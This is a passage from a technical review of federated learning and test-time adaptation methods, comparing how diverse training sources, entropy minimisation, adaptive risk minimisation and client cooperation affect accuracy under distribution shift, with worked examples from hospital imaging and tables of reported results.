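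A model can have a smaller gap between training and test loss and still be worse. In the example with optima at 0 and 1, suppose both clients have so much data that training and test losses are equal. Averaging the fully trained models then gives a generalisation error of zero, but the average loss is 0.625 instead of 0.225, because drift raises training and test loss alike. The claim is therefore compatible with Hussaini and colleagues' finding that an extreme partition halves accuracy. It is also no reason to expect better results at a hospital outside the federation.

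### Federations of hospitals

Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained a model at 20 institutions to predict patients' future oxygen needs from vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Its average AUC across the participating sites was 16% higher than that of models from single sites. Its generalisability, which the paper measures as average AUC on other sites' test data, was 38% higher.

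The second figure probably overstates the benefit for a new hospital. The federated model had already trained on patients from the other sites, while a single-site model had not, so only the single-site models have a participation gap there. Dayan and colleagues also tested the federated model at hospitals outside the federation. At the largest of these, it detected 95.0% of the patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours, and correctly cleared 88.2% of the others. This is good evidence that the model works at a new hospital, but these two percentages alone do not show how much the variety of training sites contributed.

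Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. It was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. The public data came from 16 sites but included only 231 patients. The federation had about 27 times as many patients and more than four times as many sites, and either could explain the improvement. A future federation could separate the two effects by training one model on patients from a few hospitals and another on the same number of patients from many, then testing both at hospitals left out of training.

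## Does diverse training make test-time adaptation work better?

A model trained on X-rays from 71 hospitals can still do badly at a new one. Test-time adaptation tries to correct the model there, using only the unlabelled X-rays that the new hospital wants diagnosed. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) distinguishes this from source-free adaptation, in which a model adapts to the hospital's whole collection of images before making any diagnoses. Diverse training might make adaptation work better by providing a better starting model, but it might also reduce the benefit of adaptation by leaving fewer mistakes to fix.

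### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a common scale. For a feature with value $x$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the layer outputs

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ during training. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch of training images and stores running averages of them. The simplest adaptation method replaces these averages with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed from the new hospital's images.

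Suppose half of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia. A feature averages −1 for healthy patients and +1 for patients with pneumonia, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A model trained there can predict pneumonia whenever the feature is above its mean of 0, and it is right for 98% of patients. At a new hospital, the scanner adds 4 to every value, so the model predicts pneumonia for everyone and is right half of the time. Subtracting the new hospital's mean of 4 from each value restores the accuracy to 98%.

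This works only if the mean changed because of the scanner, not the patients. Suppose the new hospital has A's scanner but only 10% of its patients have pneumonia. The mean is then −0.8, and subtracting it moves the average healthy patient from −1 to −0.2, close to the threshold. Accuracy falls from 98% to 69%, although nothing about the images of healthy or sick patients has changed.

The batch must also be large enough. If half of the patients are sick, the mean over four random patients has a standard error of 0.56, compared with 0.14 for 64 patients.

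The method can work very well when its assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and fog. At the highest level of corruption, re-estimating the statistics lowered a network's error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%.

### Minimising entropy

Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It tries to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

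$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Entropy is low when the model is confident. A prediction of 60% pneumonia has an entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 90% has an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues found that confident predictions on corrupted photographs were more often correct, so they use confidence as a substitute for labels. For each batch, Tent does the following:

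1. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch.
2. It outputs predictions and calculates their average entropy.
3. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. It uses the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the next batch.

These parameters make up less than 1% of the network. In the Tent experiments, updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model. Tent lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10-C further, to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. It did not help on ImageNet-V2, where the photographs are new but not corrupted.

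A model can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. If it predicts with complete certainty that every patient is healthy, the entropy of its predictions is zero, the lowest possible value. Tent makes this collapse less likely by adapting to a whole batch at once, because all the images in it share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. But if nearly all patients in the batch are healthy, a general shift towards "healthy" lowers the entropy of most predictions.

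Tent can also reinforce mistakes. When a model was trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Tent lowered its error rate on MNIST's handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0% in a single pass. When a model was trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%, probably because a model that gets seven in ten answers wrong mostly becomes more confident in wrong answers. House numbers are more varied than MNIST digits, so these results fit the idea that diverse training gives adaptation a better start. However, MNIST is also an easier test than SVHN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

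Several later methods try to adapt only to reliable predictions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA uses only images whose entropy is below a threshold, while SAR looks for parameters where small changes hardly affect the entropy. Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *POEM* that the results depend heavily on the threshold, and that an image's entropy may start just above it and drop below it once the model has adapted. They therefore repeat the selection several times on the same batch. Filtering by entropy still cannot remove confident mistakes, such as those of a model that relies on a breathing tube to diagnose pneumonia.

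Test-time adaptation can also lower accuracy when a batch mixes domains. *DomainAdaptor* (2023) tested Tent on a network trained only on the photographs in PACS. Tent raised accuracy from 59.1% to 67.5% on art paintings alone, but lowered it from 39.9% to 36.8% on a mixture of paintings and sketches. So even if variety among training hospitals is useful, a company that processes X-rays for many hospitals should probably adapt its model to each hospital separately.

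### Auxiliary tasks and class templates

Test-time training uses an extra task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. During training, the network learns both this task and the diagnosis, with most layers shared between them. At the new hospital, the method first trains the shared layers to predict rotations of the incoming images, then uses the updated layers for diagnosis.

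This can work on a single image, whereas Tent needs a batch. But a hospital cannot apply it to a model trained without the extra task, and the task has to remain meaningful on the new images. A slide of tissue has no natural upright position, so its rotation is undefined. A chest X-ray has one, but if every film has an "L" in one corner, the network could recognise the rotation from the letter and learn nothing about lungs. Wang and colleagues also warn that too much progress on the extra task can interfere with the main one.

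T3A (test-time template adjuster) changes only the classifier and keeps the features fixed. A network's last layer typically has a weight vector for each class, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches the image's features. T3A uses these vectors as templates and starts a list for each class with its original template. After classifying a new image, it adds the image's features to the predicted class's list and keeps only the entries with the lowest entropy. The average of each list becomes the new template for that class.

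T3A can process images one at a time and requires no gradient steps. A class that never appears keeps its original template. But if the model confidently misdiagnoses many healthy patients with pneumonia, the pneumonia template will move towards the features of healthy lungs. T3A also cannot improve poor features, which were the main cause of error in Galstyan and colleagues' tissue-image networks.

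### Four results to compare

To find out whether diverse training makes test-time adaptation work better, a study needs to test models trained on few sources and models trained on many, each with and without adaptation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training data | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 images from one hospital | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
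| 1,000 images from each of 20 hospitals | 65% | 70% | 5 points |

Training on 20 hospitals and then adapting gives the best final accuracy, but adaptation adds less to this diverse model, so there is less reason to accept the extra computation and risk. Reporting only the top row would exaggerate the benefit of adaptation for models trained on many sources. If a study reports only the right-hand accuracies, readers can't tell whether a model adapted better or was more accurate to begin with.

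The diverse model makes fewer mistakes before adaptation, so there are fewer to correct. The smaller gain therefore does not necessarily mean that adaptation works worse. Adaptation removes a similar share of the mistakes in both rows, 16% in the first and 14% in the second. If accuracy in the second row had risen from 65% to 75%, diversity would have helped adaptation by both measures, the gain in accuracy and the share of mistakes removed.

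Both models need the same amount of training data and the same test batches, and nobody may use the new hospital's labels to tune the adaptation. The experiment also has to be large. If each of the four accuracies has an independent standard error of one point, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of two points. The three-point difference in the example could then easily be due to chance.

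The choice of single source also matters. *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023) gives accuracies for networks trained on one PACS domain and tested on another. With a training method called RSC and no adaptation, accuracy on cartoons was 66.3% after training on art paintings but only 41.3% after training on photographs. Using only photographs as the single source would overestimate the value of diversity, so the experiment should use each source in turn.

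### How pooling can interfere with adaptation

Diverse training can make a harmless adaptation method harmful. Suppose a team training on patients from hospital A adds an equal number from hospital B, whose scanner raises the feature in the earlier example by 4. The feature now averages −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick patients at A, and 3 and 5 at B. If every training batch mixes the two hospitals, the normalisation layer subtracts their combined mean of 2. The later layers can still learn a separate threshold for each hospital, because the values from A and B hardly overlap.

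Now the team uses the model at a new hospital with B's type of scanner. With the stored statistics, the values fall in the range the model learned for B, and it is right for 97% of patients. With re-estimated statistics, the values move to the middle and spread out, so they no longer match the ranges that the later layers learned. The table compares this model with one trained only at A and one trained on batches that each come from a single hospital. The comparison assumes large batches and equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at every hospital.

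| Training | Accuracy with stored statistics | Accuracy with re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 50% | 98% |
| A and B, mixed batches | 97% | 54% |
| A and B, one hospital per batch | 51% | 98% |

With mixed batches, adding the second hospital makes adaptation unnecessary and even harmful. When each batch comes from a single hospital, the model learns one threshold that works after re-estimation, but it then depends on adaptation. A real network has thousands of features and would probably fail less severely. Still, the example shows that the effect of diversity on adaptation can depend on how images are grouped into batches during training, even when the images are the same.

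### Learning how to adapt

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, turn this observation into a general training method. Adaptive risk minimisation, or ARM, trains a model to make good predictions after it has adapted. Each training step imitates the arrival of a new hospital:

1. Choose one training source at random and draw $K$ labelled images from it.
2. Adapt the model to these images without using their labels.
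3. Let the adapted model classify the same images, and use the labels to calculate its loss.
4. Change both the original model and the adaptation procedure to reduce this loss.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $g$ and $\phi$ for those of the adaptation procedure $h$, ARM solves

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb E_{\text{source}}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

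Zhang and colleagues test three versions. ARM-BN re-estimates normalisation statistics and takes each training batch from one source, as in the last row of the table above. ARM-CML uses a second network to turn each image into a vector, then averages the vectors over the batch and gives the average to the classifier as a description of the source. ARM-LL learns a loss that requires no labels, then adapts the model with gradient steps on that loss.

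An adaptive model, unlike a fixed classifier, can label the same image differently depending on its source. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a handwritten character could be a "2" or an "a", depending on who wrote it. The model trained by pooling wrongly labelled it "2". The ARM model made the same mistake when given only two unlabelled characters, but correctly labelled it "a" when given a batch of 50 from the same writer. Invariance methods cannot resolve such cases, because no feature of the character alone determines its label.

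#### Comparisons with pooled training

Zhang and colleagues used four image tasks. The first uses digits rotated by 14 angles, all of which occur in training, although some are rare. The second tests models on letters and digits written by 35 people who supplied no training data. The other two use corrupted photographs, with 56 corruptions for training and 22 others for testing. The table shows average accuracy across the test groups.

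| Method | Rotated digits | New writers | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, no adaptation | 93.6% | 80.1% | 69.8% | 41.4% |
| Pooled training, re-estimated statistics | 93.9% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 42.8% |
| ARM-BN | 95.3% | 85.7% | 80.9% | 44.9% |
| Context network trained on mixed batches | 94.2% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 42.3% |
| ARM-CML | 96.7% | 85.7% | 79.2% | 43.3% |

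The best version of ARM had the highest average accuracy on every task and also did best on the hardest test group. Accuracy for the worst new writer rose from 62.9% with pooled training to 72.6% with ARM-BN. Individual versions were less consistent. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, ARM-CML was slightly less accurate than pooled training with re-estimated statistics.

On the corrupted photographs in CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics added 9.6 points, and ARM-BN added another 1.5. For new writers, re-estimation added only 1.0 point, and ARM-BN added another 4.6. Writers differ in more than the average brightness of their characters, so a model probably has more to learn about adapting to them.

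The last two rows of the table provide the cleanest evidence about the role of sources. Both methods have a context network and use the same training data, but one draws each training batch from a single source and the other from a mixture. Drawing each batch from a single source added between 1.0 and 11.0 points, so grouping images by source helped the model learn to adapt. Both methods used the same number of sources, so the comparison does not show whether more sources would help.

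Source labels can also help without adaptation. On new writers, a feature alignment method that used source labels but did not adapt to the test images reached 82.3% accuracy. Test-time training, which adapted to the test images without using source labels, reached 83.4%. The two best versions of ARM used source labels and adapted to the test images, and they reached 85.7%.

Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected adaptation to help, so the results are weak evidence of how often it helps in general. They contrast their tasks with those in DomainBed, most of which assume that one fixed relation between images and labels works everywhere. Their method also needs more information, namely source labels during training and a group of test images from the same source. The group can be small. When images arrived one at a time, ARM-CML and ARM-BN came close to their full accuracy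 after fewer than 10 rotated digits or 25 Tiny ImageNet-C photographs.

#### Why the number of sources should matter

An adaptive model has to learn how the appearance of a hospital's images relates to their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues note that if the two are independent, seeing a batch of images gives no advantage. Each training hospital provides only one example of this relation, however many patients it has.

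In the earlier example, hospital A labels doubtful X-rays negative and hospital B labels them positive. If the hospitals are easy to distinguish, an adaptive model can apply A's rule at A and B's rule at B. But data from only two hospitals can't show whether the labelling rule goes with the scanner, the patients' ages or the text marker. The model might choose the rule based on the scanner, and then mislabel every doubtful image at a third hospital that has A's scanner and B's rule. Training on fifty hospitals could show which of these differences, if any, tend to accompany each rule. This is a stronger reason to expect many sources to help than the idea that they give adaptation a better starting point, but it applies only to methods that learn how to adapt.

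In-context risk minimisation, from *Context is Environment* (2023), applies a similar idea to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The network receives a sequence of unlabelled images from one source and classifies each image using the earlier ones as context. It learns to use this context during training, and its weights stay fixed at the new hospital. Like ARM-CML, it must be trained on several sources to learn which clues in the context matter.

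Other methods give each source its own part of the model. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) trains one classifier for each source. At test time, the method keeps the classifiers fixed and adjusts the rest of the model to reduce their disagreement about the new images. With only one source, there would be no disagreement to reduce. The method cannot detect a mistake that the classifiers learn from every source, because they may agree on the wrong diagnosis from the start.

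*Visual Prompt Tuning for Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes an extension in which all sources share a network, but each source also has its own small set of learned inputs, called prompts. Adaptation to a new domain starts from the average of these prompts. The paper's reason for separate prompts is that shared invariant features are hard to learn when the sources are diverse and leave out useful knowledge about individual sources.

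### What existing tests vary

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) benchmarks ten adaptation methods. According to *BoTTA* (2025), this benchmark showed that the methods are sensitive to their settings, depend on the model they start from, and have limited robustness. The dependence on the starting model suggests that training sources matter, but it does not show whether more sources would increase or reduce the gain from adaptation. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) warns that severe changes in class proportions can make adaptation collapse, so CLIP's broad pretraining does not seem to remove this risk.

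Gains can also be small on natural differences between images. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023), even the best possible choice of method and settings improved accuracy on Office-Home by only 2–3% over no adaptation. Choosing them with unlabelled data gave worse results, because the selection rules often failed to detect when adaptation had made the model worse. In the same study, Tent with proper selection worked well on corrupted photographs.

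Taking the four results from separate studies cannot isolate the effect of diverse training, because the studies differ in other ways too. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimated statistics raised accuracy by 23.5 points for Wang and colleagues' network, which had trained only on clean photographs, and by 9.6 points for Zhang and colleagues' network, which had trained on 56 corruptions. But the two studies also used different test corruptions and training procedures, so the smaller gain cannot be attributed to more diverse training. The network trained on clean photographs even had the higher final accuracy (82.7% against 79.4%).

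More recent evaluations mostly compare adaptation methods and keep the training sources fixed. *Tempora* (2026) tests nine methods on ImageNet-C, all starting from the same kind of network trained on ImageNet. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses DomainNet and four WILDS datasets and adapts to each new domain with 16 images. On DomainNet, it always trains on five domains and tests on the sixth, so it has no single-domain model for comparison. *BoTTA*'s list of what earlier benchmarks varied includes the type of shift, the order of the test images and the amount of computation, but not the number of training sources. Domain generalisation and test-time adaptation remain fairly separate literatures. Even Noori's doctoral thesis, *Dealing with Domain Shift in Deep Learning* (2026), which covers both, treats them in separate parts.

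A search found no study, including among work from 2025 and 2026, that fills all four cells with the amount of training data fixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides half of the design. It increases the variety of training domains without increasing the training budget, using digits that vary in both rotation and colour. Running each of its models with and without adaptation would provide the missing comparison, at least for artificial shifts. Controlling rotation and colour separately would be useful because adaptation may help with a new rotation but make a model more confident in a misleading colour.

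## How does test-time adaptation work in a federation of differing clients?

Hospitals in a federation can have different scanners and patients while they train the shared model, and any one of them may also buy a new scanner later. *Is Heterogeneity Notorious?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues) calls the first difference inter-client heterogeneity and the second intra-client heterogeneity. If client $i$ has the distribution $P_i$ during training and $Q_i$ during use, inter-client heterogeneity means that $P_i\neq P_j$ for two clients, and intra-client heterogeneity means that $P_i\neq Q_i$ for one client. Most research on federated learning concerns inter-client heterogeneity, but test-time adaptation has to deal with intra-client heterogeneity.

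### Digits from one dataset or four

Tan and colleagues suspected that differences between clients could prepare a model for later shifts. They tested this with five collections of digit images, including MNIST and SVHN. Four clients trained a small network by federated averaging, and the test images came from a collection that no client had. The clients either all held images from the same collection or each held images from a different one. The model was more accurate on the test images when the clients' collections differed.

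Both set-ups had four clients, so the number of clients cannot explain the result. Client drift should also have been worse in the varied federation, which makes its lead more impressive. But Tan and colleagues do not give the number of images in each set-up, so a difference in quantity may have contributed. The experiment did not include test-time adaptation, so it is evidence that diverse training produces a better model, but it does not show whether such a model adapts better.

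### Contrastive training and adaptation

FedICON, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, uses nearly the same contrastive loss in training and in use. During training, each client makes two altered copies of every image, and an encoder turns each copy into a vector $z$. If $P(x)$ contains the other images with the same label as $x$, the loss for $x$ is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\log\frac{\exp(z_x\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne x}\exp(z_x\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

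where $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. This pulls images of the same digit together and pushes different digits apart. The server averages the clients' encoders after each round. The clients then keep the encoder fixed and train a linear classifier on top of it, first jointly and then separately.

Test images have no labels, so the client can match each image only with an altered copy of itself. It adjusts its encoder to bring each such pair together and leaves the classifier unchanged. The client now treats other images of the same digit as mismatches, so adaptation also pushes some of those images apart.

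The table gives accuracies averaged over each dataset's domains. Office-10 has photographs of office objects from four sources. Tent, which minimises entropy, starts from the FedAvg model.

| Test | Clients training alone | FedAvg | FedAvg with Tent | FedICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, corrupted | 34.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% | 62.2% |
| Digits, unseen collection | 25.2% | 46.1% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
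| Office-10, unseen source | 27.0% | 45.2% | 40.1% | 49.7% |
| DomainNet, corrupted | 63.4% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 68.8% |

FedICON did best in all four tests, while Tent lowered accuracy in two of them. On DomainNet, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, federated averaging was barely better than having each client train alone, so the other clients' data added little.

Tan and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of FedICON's three components (contrastive training, sharing the model and adaptation) on the corrupted digits. Sharing the model helped most, raising accuracy from 34.0% to 55.0% on its own. They report that adaptation added about 1 to 5 points. The eight accuracies best fit this description if, without contrastive training, adaptation added 5.9 points for clients that trained alone and about 4.4 points for the federation. With contrastive training, the gains would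 be 1.1 and about 2.8 points.

This comes close to the four-cell comparison of the previous section, but the results are inconsistent. The federation gained less from adaptation than clients training alone in one case and more in the other. Both differences could be noise, since the accuracy of clients training alone had a standard error of 3.1 points. The comparison also lacks the main control, because a client that trained alone had only its own share of the data.

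When Tan and colleagues split the same digits among more clients, from 5 up to 80, accuracy fell for both FedICON and federated averaging. Accuracy also fell steadily for federated averaging as clients made more passes through their local data per round, whereas FedICON improved with some extra local training.

### Learning how fast each part should adapt

FedICON adapts the same part of the network whatever the kind of shift. Bao, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning*, argue that the part to adapt should depend on the shift, and that a federation can use the differences among its clients to learn which part that is. Their method, ATP, is for clients that join after training and have no labelled data.

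ATP gives each module of the network its own adaptation rate, $\alpha$. A module is a small unit such as one layer's weights or its stored means. With the shared model $w_G$ already trained and fixed, the clients learn the rates as follows:

1. A client takes a batch of its training images and, without using the labels, computes a direction $h$ for each module. For weights, this is the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions. For stored statistics, it is the batch's value minus the stored one.
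2. The client moves each module to $w_G+\alpha h$.
3. It uses the labels to calculate the adapted model's loss, then changes the rates to reduce that loss.
4. After several batches, the server averages the clients' rates and sends them back.

A rate increases if the direction chosen without labels agrees with the direction computed with labels. A new client downloads the model and the rates and needs to run only the first two steps. In the online version of ATP, the client averages the directions from all batches so far and always starts from $w_G$, so repeated updates cannot move the model further and further from $w_G$.

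Rates can also be negative. In the earlier example of a hospital where only 10% of patients were sick, replacing the stored mean of 0 with the new mean of −0.8, which is a rate of 1 in ATP, made the model much less accurate. A rate of −0.34 would move the stored mean to 0.27, making the model less likely to diagnose pneumonia and raising accuracy from 97.7% to 98.8%. If the scanner had changed rather than the patients, a rate of 1 would have been right. ATP did learn negative rates for stored statistics when clients differed in their labels and positive rates when they differed in their images.

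Bao and colleagues split CIFAR-10's photographs among 240 training clients and 60 new ones. The new clients had unusual class proportions, kinds of image corruption that did not occur in training, or both. EM, one of the methods in the table, estimates the new class proportions and adjusts the predictions to match.

| Method | New corruptions | Different class proportions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
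| No adaptation | 69.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| Tent | 71.8% | 50.1% | 46.1% |
| EM | 65.2% | 80.7% | 69.9% |
| ATP, online | 74.1% | 82.0% | 75.4% |

Tent and EM each improved accuracy under the shift they were designed for and lowered it under the other. ATP improved accuracy in every column. On unseen PACS domains with unusual class proportions, it also raised average accuracy from 77.7% to 85.3%.

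#### Do more varied clients teach better rates?

In the most direct test, Bao and colleagues learned the rates under one kind of shift and used them under another.

| How the training clients differed | New corruptions | Different class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Corruptions only | 73.7% | 65.1% |
| Class proportions only | 68.0% | 79.9% |
| Both | 72.7% | 78.9% |

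Rates learned from clients that differed in only one way made the model worse under the other kind of shift. Rates learned from clients that differed in both ways worked for both kinds, though they did one point worse than the specialised rates. So variety among the training clients helped, provided it included the new client's kind of shift. The experiment varied the kind of difference between clients, but not the number of clients or the size of the differences.

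A theorem in the same paper concerns the number of clients. With $N$ clients and $K$ batches from each, the probability that the error on the client population differs from the error on the training clients by more than $\epsilon$ is bounded by an expression that shrinks like

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{NK}{(\sqrt K+1)^2}\right).$$

The second fraction acts as an effective sample size. It is 131 for 240 clients with 8 batches each, but would be just under 1 if the same 1,920 batches came from a single client. Adding batches from the same clients cannot raise it above $N$, much as adding patients from the same hospitals did little to reduce the variance in the earlier formula. However, this is only an upper bound, and it assumes that new clients come from the same population as the training clients.

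### Blending a shared and a personal classifier

Clients that took part in training have another resource, which is a classifier fitted to their own labelled data. Such a classifier is accurate as long as the data stay the same. Jiang and Lin (2022), in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, give each client's network two classifiers, or heads, on top of shared features. All clients train the global head together, and each trains a personal head alone. For each new image, the output is

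$$\hat y = e\,\hat y_{\text{global}}+(1-e)\,\hat y_{\text{personal}},$$

and the method, FedTHE, chooses the weight $e$ without labels.

Choosing $e$ to make the output as confident as possible tends to favour the personal head, which can be confidently wrong about classes it has rarely seen. FedTHE therefore also compares the features of recent test images with the client's average training features and with the federation's average. Suppose a client that mostly photographs cats starts to receive trucks, whose features are at distance 5 from the client's average and distance 2 from the federation's. The second criterion is then to minimise $2e+5(1-e)$, which pushes $e$ towards 1, where only the global head is used. This criterion gets more weight the more the two heads disagree about an image.

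FedTHE+ then adjusts the whole network with MEMO, an existing method that makes the average prediction over several altered copies of an image more confident. Jiang and Lin tested FedTHE+ on CIFAR-10 with very different class proportions at each client. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs of the same kinds of object, and the mixture test combines images from the other four tests.

| Method | Client's own data | Corrupted | Other clients' data | CIFAR-10.1 | Mixture |
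|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model (FedAvg) | 64.3% | 52.1% | 64.3% | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Shared model fine-tuned by each client | 87.8% | 80.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then MEMO | 88.2% | 80.9% | 28.3% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| FedTHE+ | 90.6% | 82.7% | 58.3% | 81.9% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning halved accuracy on other clients' photographs, and MEMO lowered it slightly further. FedTHE+ recovered most of the loss because the global head had learned from clients with other classes. On the mixture, the most realistic of the five tests, FedTHE+ beat fine-tuning by only 2.3 points. Averaged over the five tests, choosing the weight $e$ by confidence alone gave 59.8% accuracy, compared with 74.4% by distance and 76.3% by FedTHE's combination of the two.

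Tan and colleagues list FedICON at 86.5% on CIFAR-10.1, well above FedTHE+ at 81.9%. However, their figures for several older methods match Jiang and Lin's exactly, including the spread between runs, so Tan and colleagues probably copied those figures. Differences in training could therefore explain part of FedICON's lead. In the same table, clients that trained alone reached 83.5%, so there was little to gain from a federation on this test because each client had so few common classes.

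### Clients that help one another during use

In all three older methods, clients stop communicating once training ends. Two methods from 2025 let them cooperate while they adapt. For example, if three hospitals have just installed the same scanner, each could learn from the others' images how the scanner changes the data.

Rajib, Iftee and colleagues (2025), in *FedCTTA*, start from a ready-made network and give it to 20 clients, whose images suffer from a changing series of corruptions. Each client adapts its copy to a small batch and sends it to the server. The server has no test images to compare the copies on, so it gives them all the same random noise and measures how far apart their average outputs are. If $d_{ij}$ is this distance, client $i$ receives an average of all the models in which client $j$ has the weight

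$$\frac{\exp(-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(-d_{ik})}.$$

With three clients at distances of 0 (client $i$ itself), 0.1 and 3, the weights are about 51%, 46% and 3%.

The table shows results when clients adapt only their batch normalisation layers. In the "alike" rows, all clients have the same corruption at any moment. In the other rows, the clients form four groups with different corruptions.

| Dataset and clients | No adaptation | Each client adapts alone | Plain averaging | FedCTTA |
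|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, alike | 58.6% | 64.8% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, four groups | 58.6% | 64.7% | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, alike | 30.2% | 56.1% | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, four groups | 30.2% | 56.0% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

On CIFAR-10-C, plain averaging beat solo adaptation by 2.6 points when clients were alike but fell 3.2 points behind it when they differed. Weighting by similarity kept most of the benefit of cooperation in both cases. Every model starts from the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain this pattern.

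Rajib and colleagues compare FedCTTA with FedTSA, a 2024 method that also favours similar clients but identifies them from averages of their image features. FedCTTA led by less than one point in all four rows, but its lead grew to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100-C with four groups when clients updated all their weights by entropy minimisation. FedTSA also has to train a component with 6.2 million parameters on the server, while FedCTTA does not.

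The drawback is that every client sends a whole model in every round, and accuracy falls if rounds are far apart. Rajib and colleagues also present FedCTTA as more private because clients don't send feature averages. This claim seems overstated, since the updated normalisation layers in each model contain averages of that client's features.

#### Sharing summaries instead of models

*Latte* (Bao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces what clients send. Each client uses a copy of CLIP, whose weights stay fixed, and keeps a memory of vectors from images that CLIP classified confidently, sorted by predicted class. For each class, the client sends the server one summary vector and gets back the most similar summaries from other clients. It then compares each new image with this combined memory, giving more weight to entries that resemble the image and have low entropy, and adds the result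 to CLIP's scores.

The table compares Latte with DMN-ZS, an existing memory method, whose clients either keep separate memories or share one. Each domain of VLCS and Terra Incognita is split among ten clients.

| Dataset | CLIP alone | Separate memories | One shared memory | Latte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 80.8% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 31.8% | 33.7% | 37.6% | 41.0% |
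| CIFAR-10-C | 65.6% | 67.4% | 63.9% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 38.9% | 39.2% | 36.6% | 39.5% |

A single shared memory helped on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita but made CLIP worse on the other three datasets. Latte was best on all four. Its large gain on Terra Incognita came mostly from one camera location, where accuracy rose from 28.3% to 51.5%. Latte did slightly worse than CLIP alone at two of the other three locations.

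In Latte's theoretical analysis of a simplified two-class problem, the bound on a client's error falls as more clients with the same distribution take part, but clients with very different distributions do not change it. A varied federation therefore helps a client at test time only if some other members resemble it. A hospital with the only scanner of its kind would gain little, however many other hospitals took part.

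Each exchange takes 614 kilobytes, less than 0.4% of the size of CLIP's image network. Accuracy hardly changed when clients communicated only once every 50 images. Methods that adapt to each image separately need no communication. One of them, Zero, came within 0.4 points of Latte on CIFAR-10-C, but it needs about 64 times as much computation because it runs the network on many altered copies of each image.

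### Sharing rules for updating a memory

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Nested Learning*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a memory, a matrix $S$ that links keys to values. For each token it computes a key $k$ and a value $v$, then updates the memory by

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\eta\,(v-S_{t-1}k)\,k^{\top}.$$

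The bracket is the old memory's error for this key. If $k$ has length 1, a step size of $\eta=1$ removes the error, and $\eta=0.5$ halves it. The memory starts empty for each text and never leaves the client. Clients train and share the rules that produce $k$, $v$ and $\eta$, which makes the method, FedNL, related to ATP. Learning happens in three nested loops: the memory changes with every token, each client's rules change during its local training, and the server averages the rules after each round.

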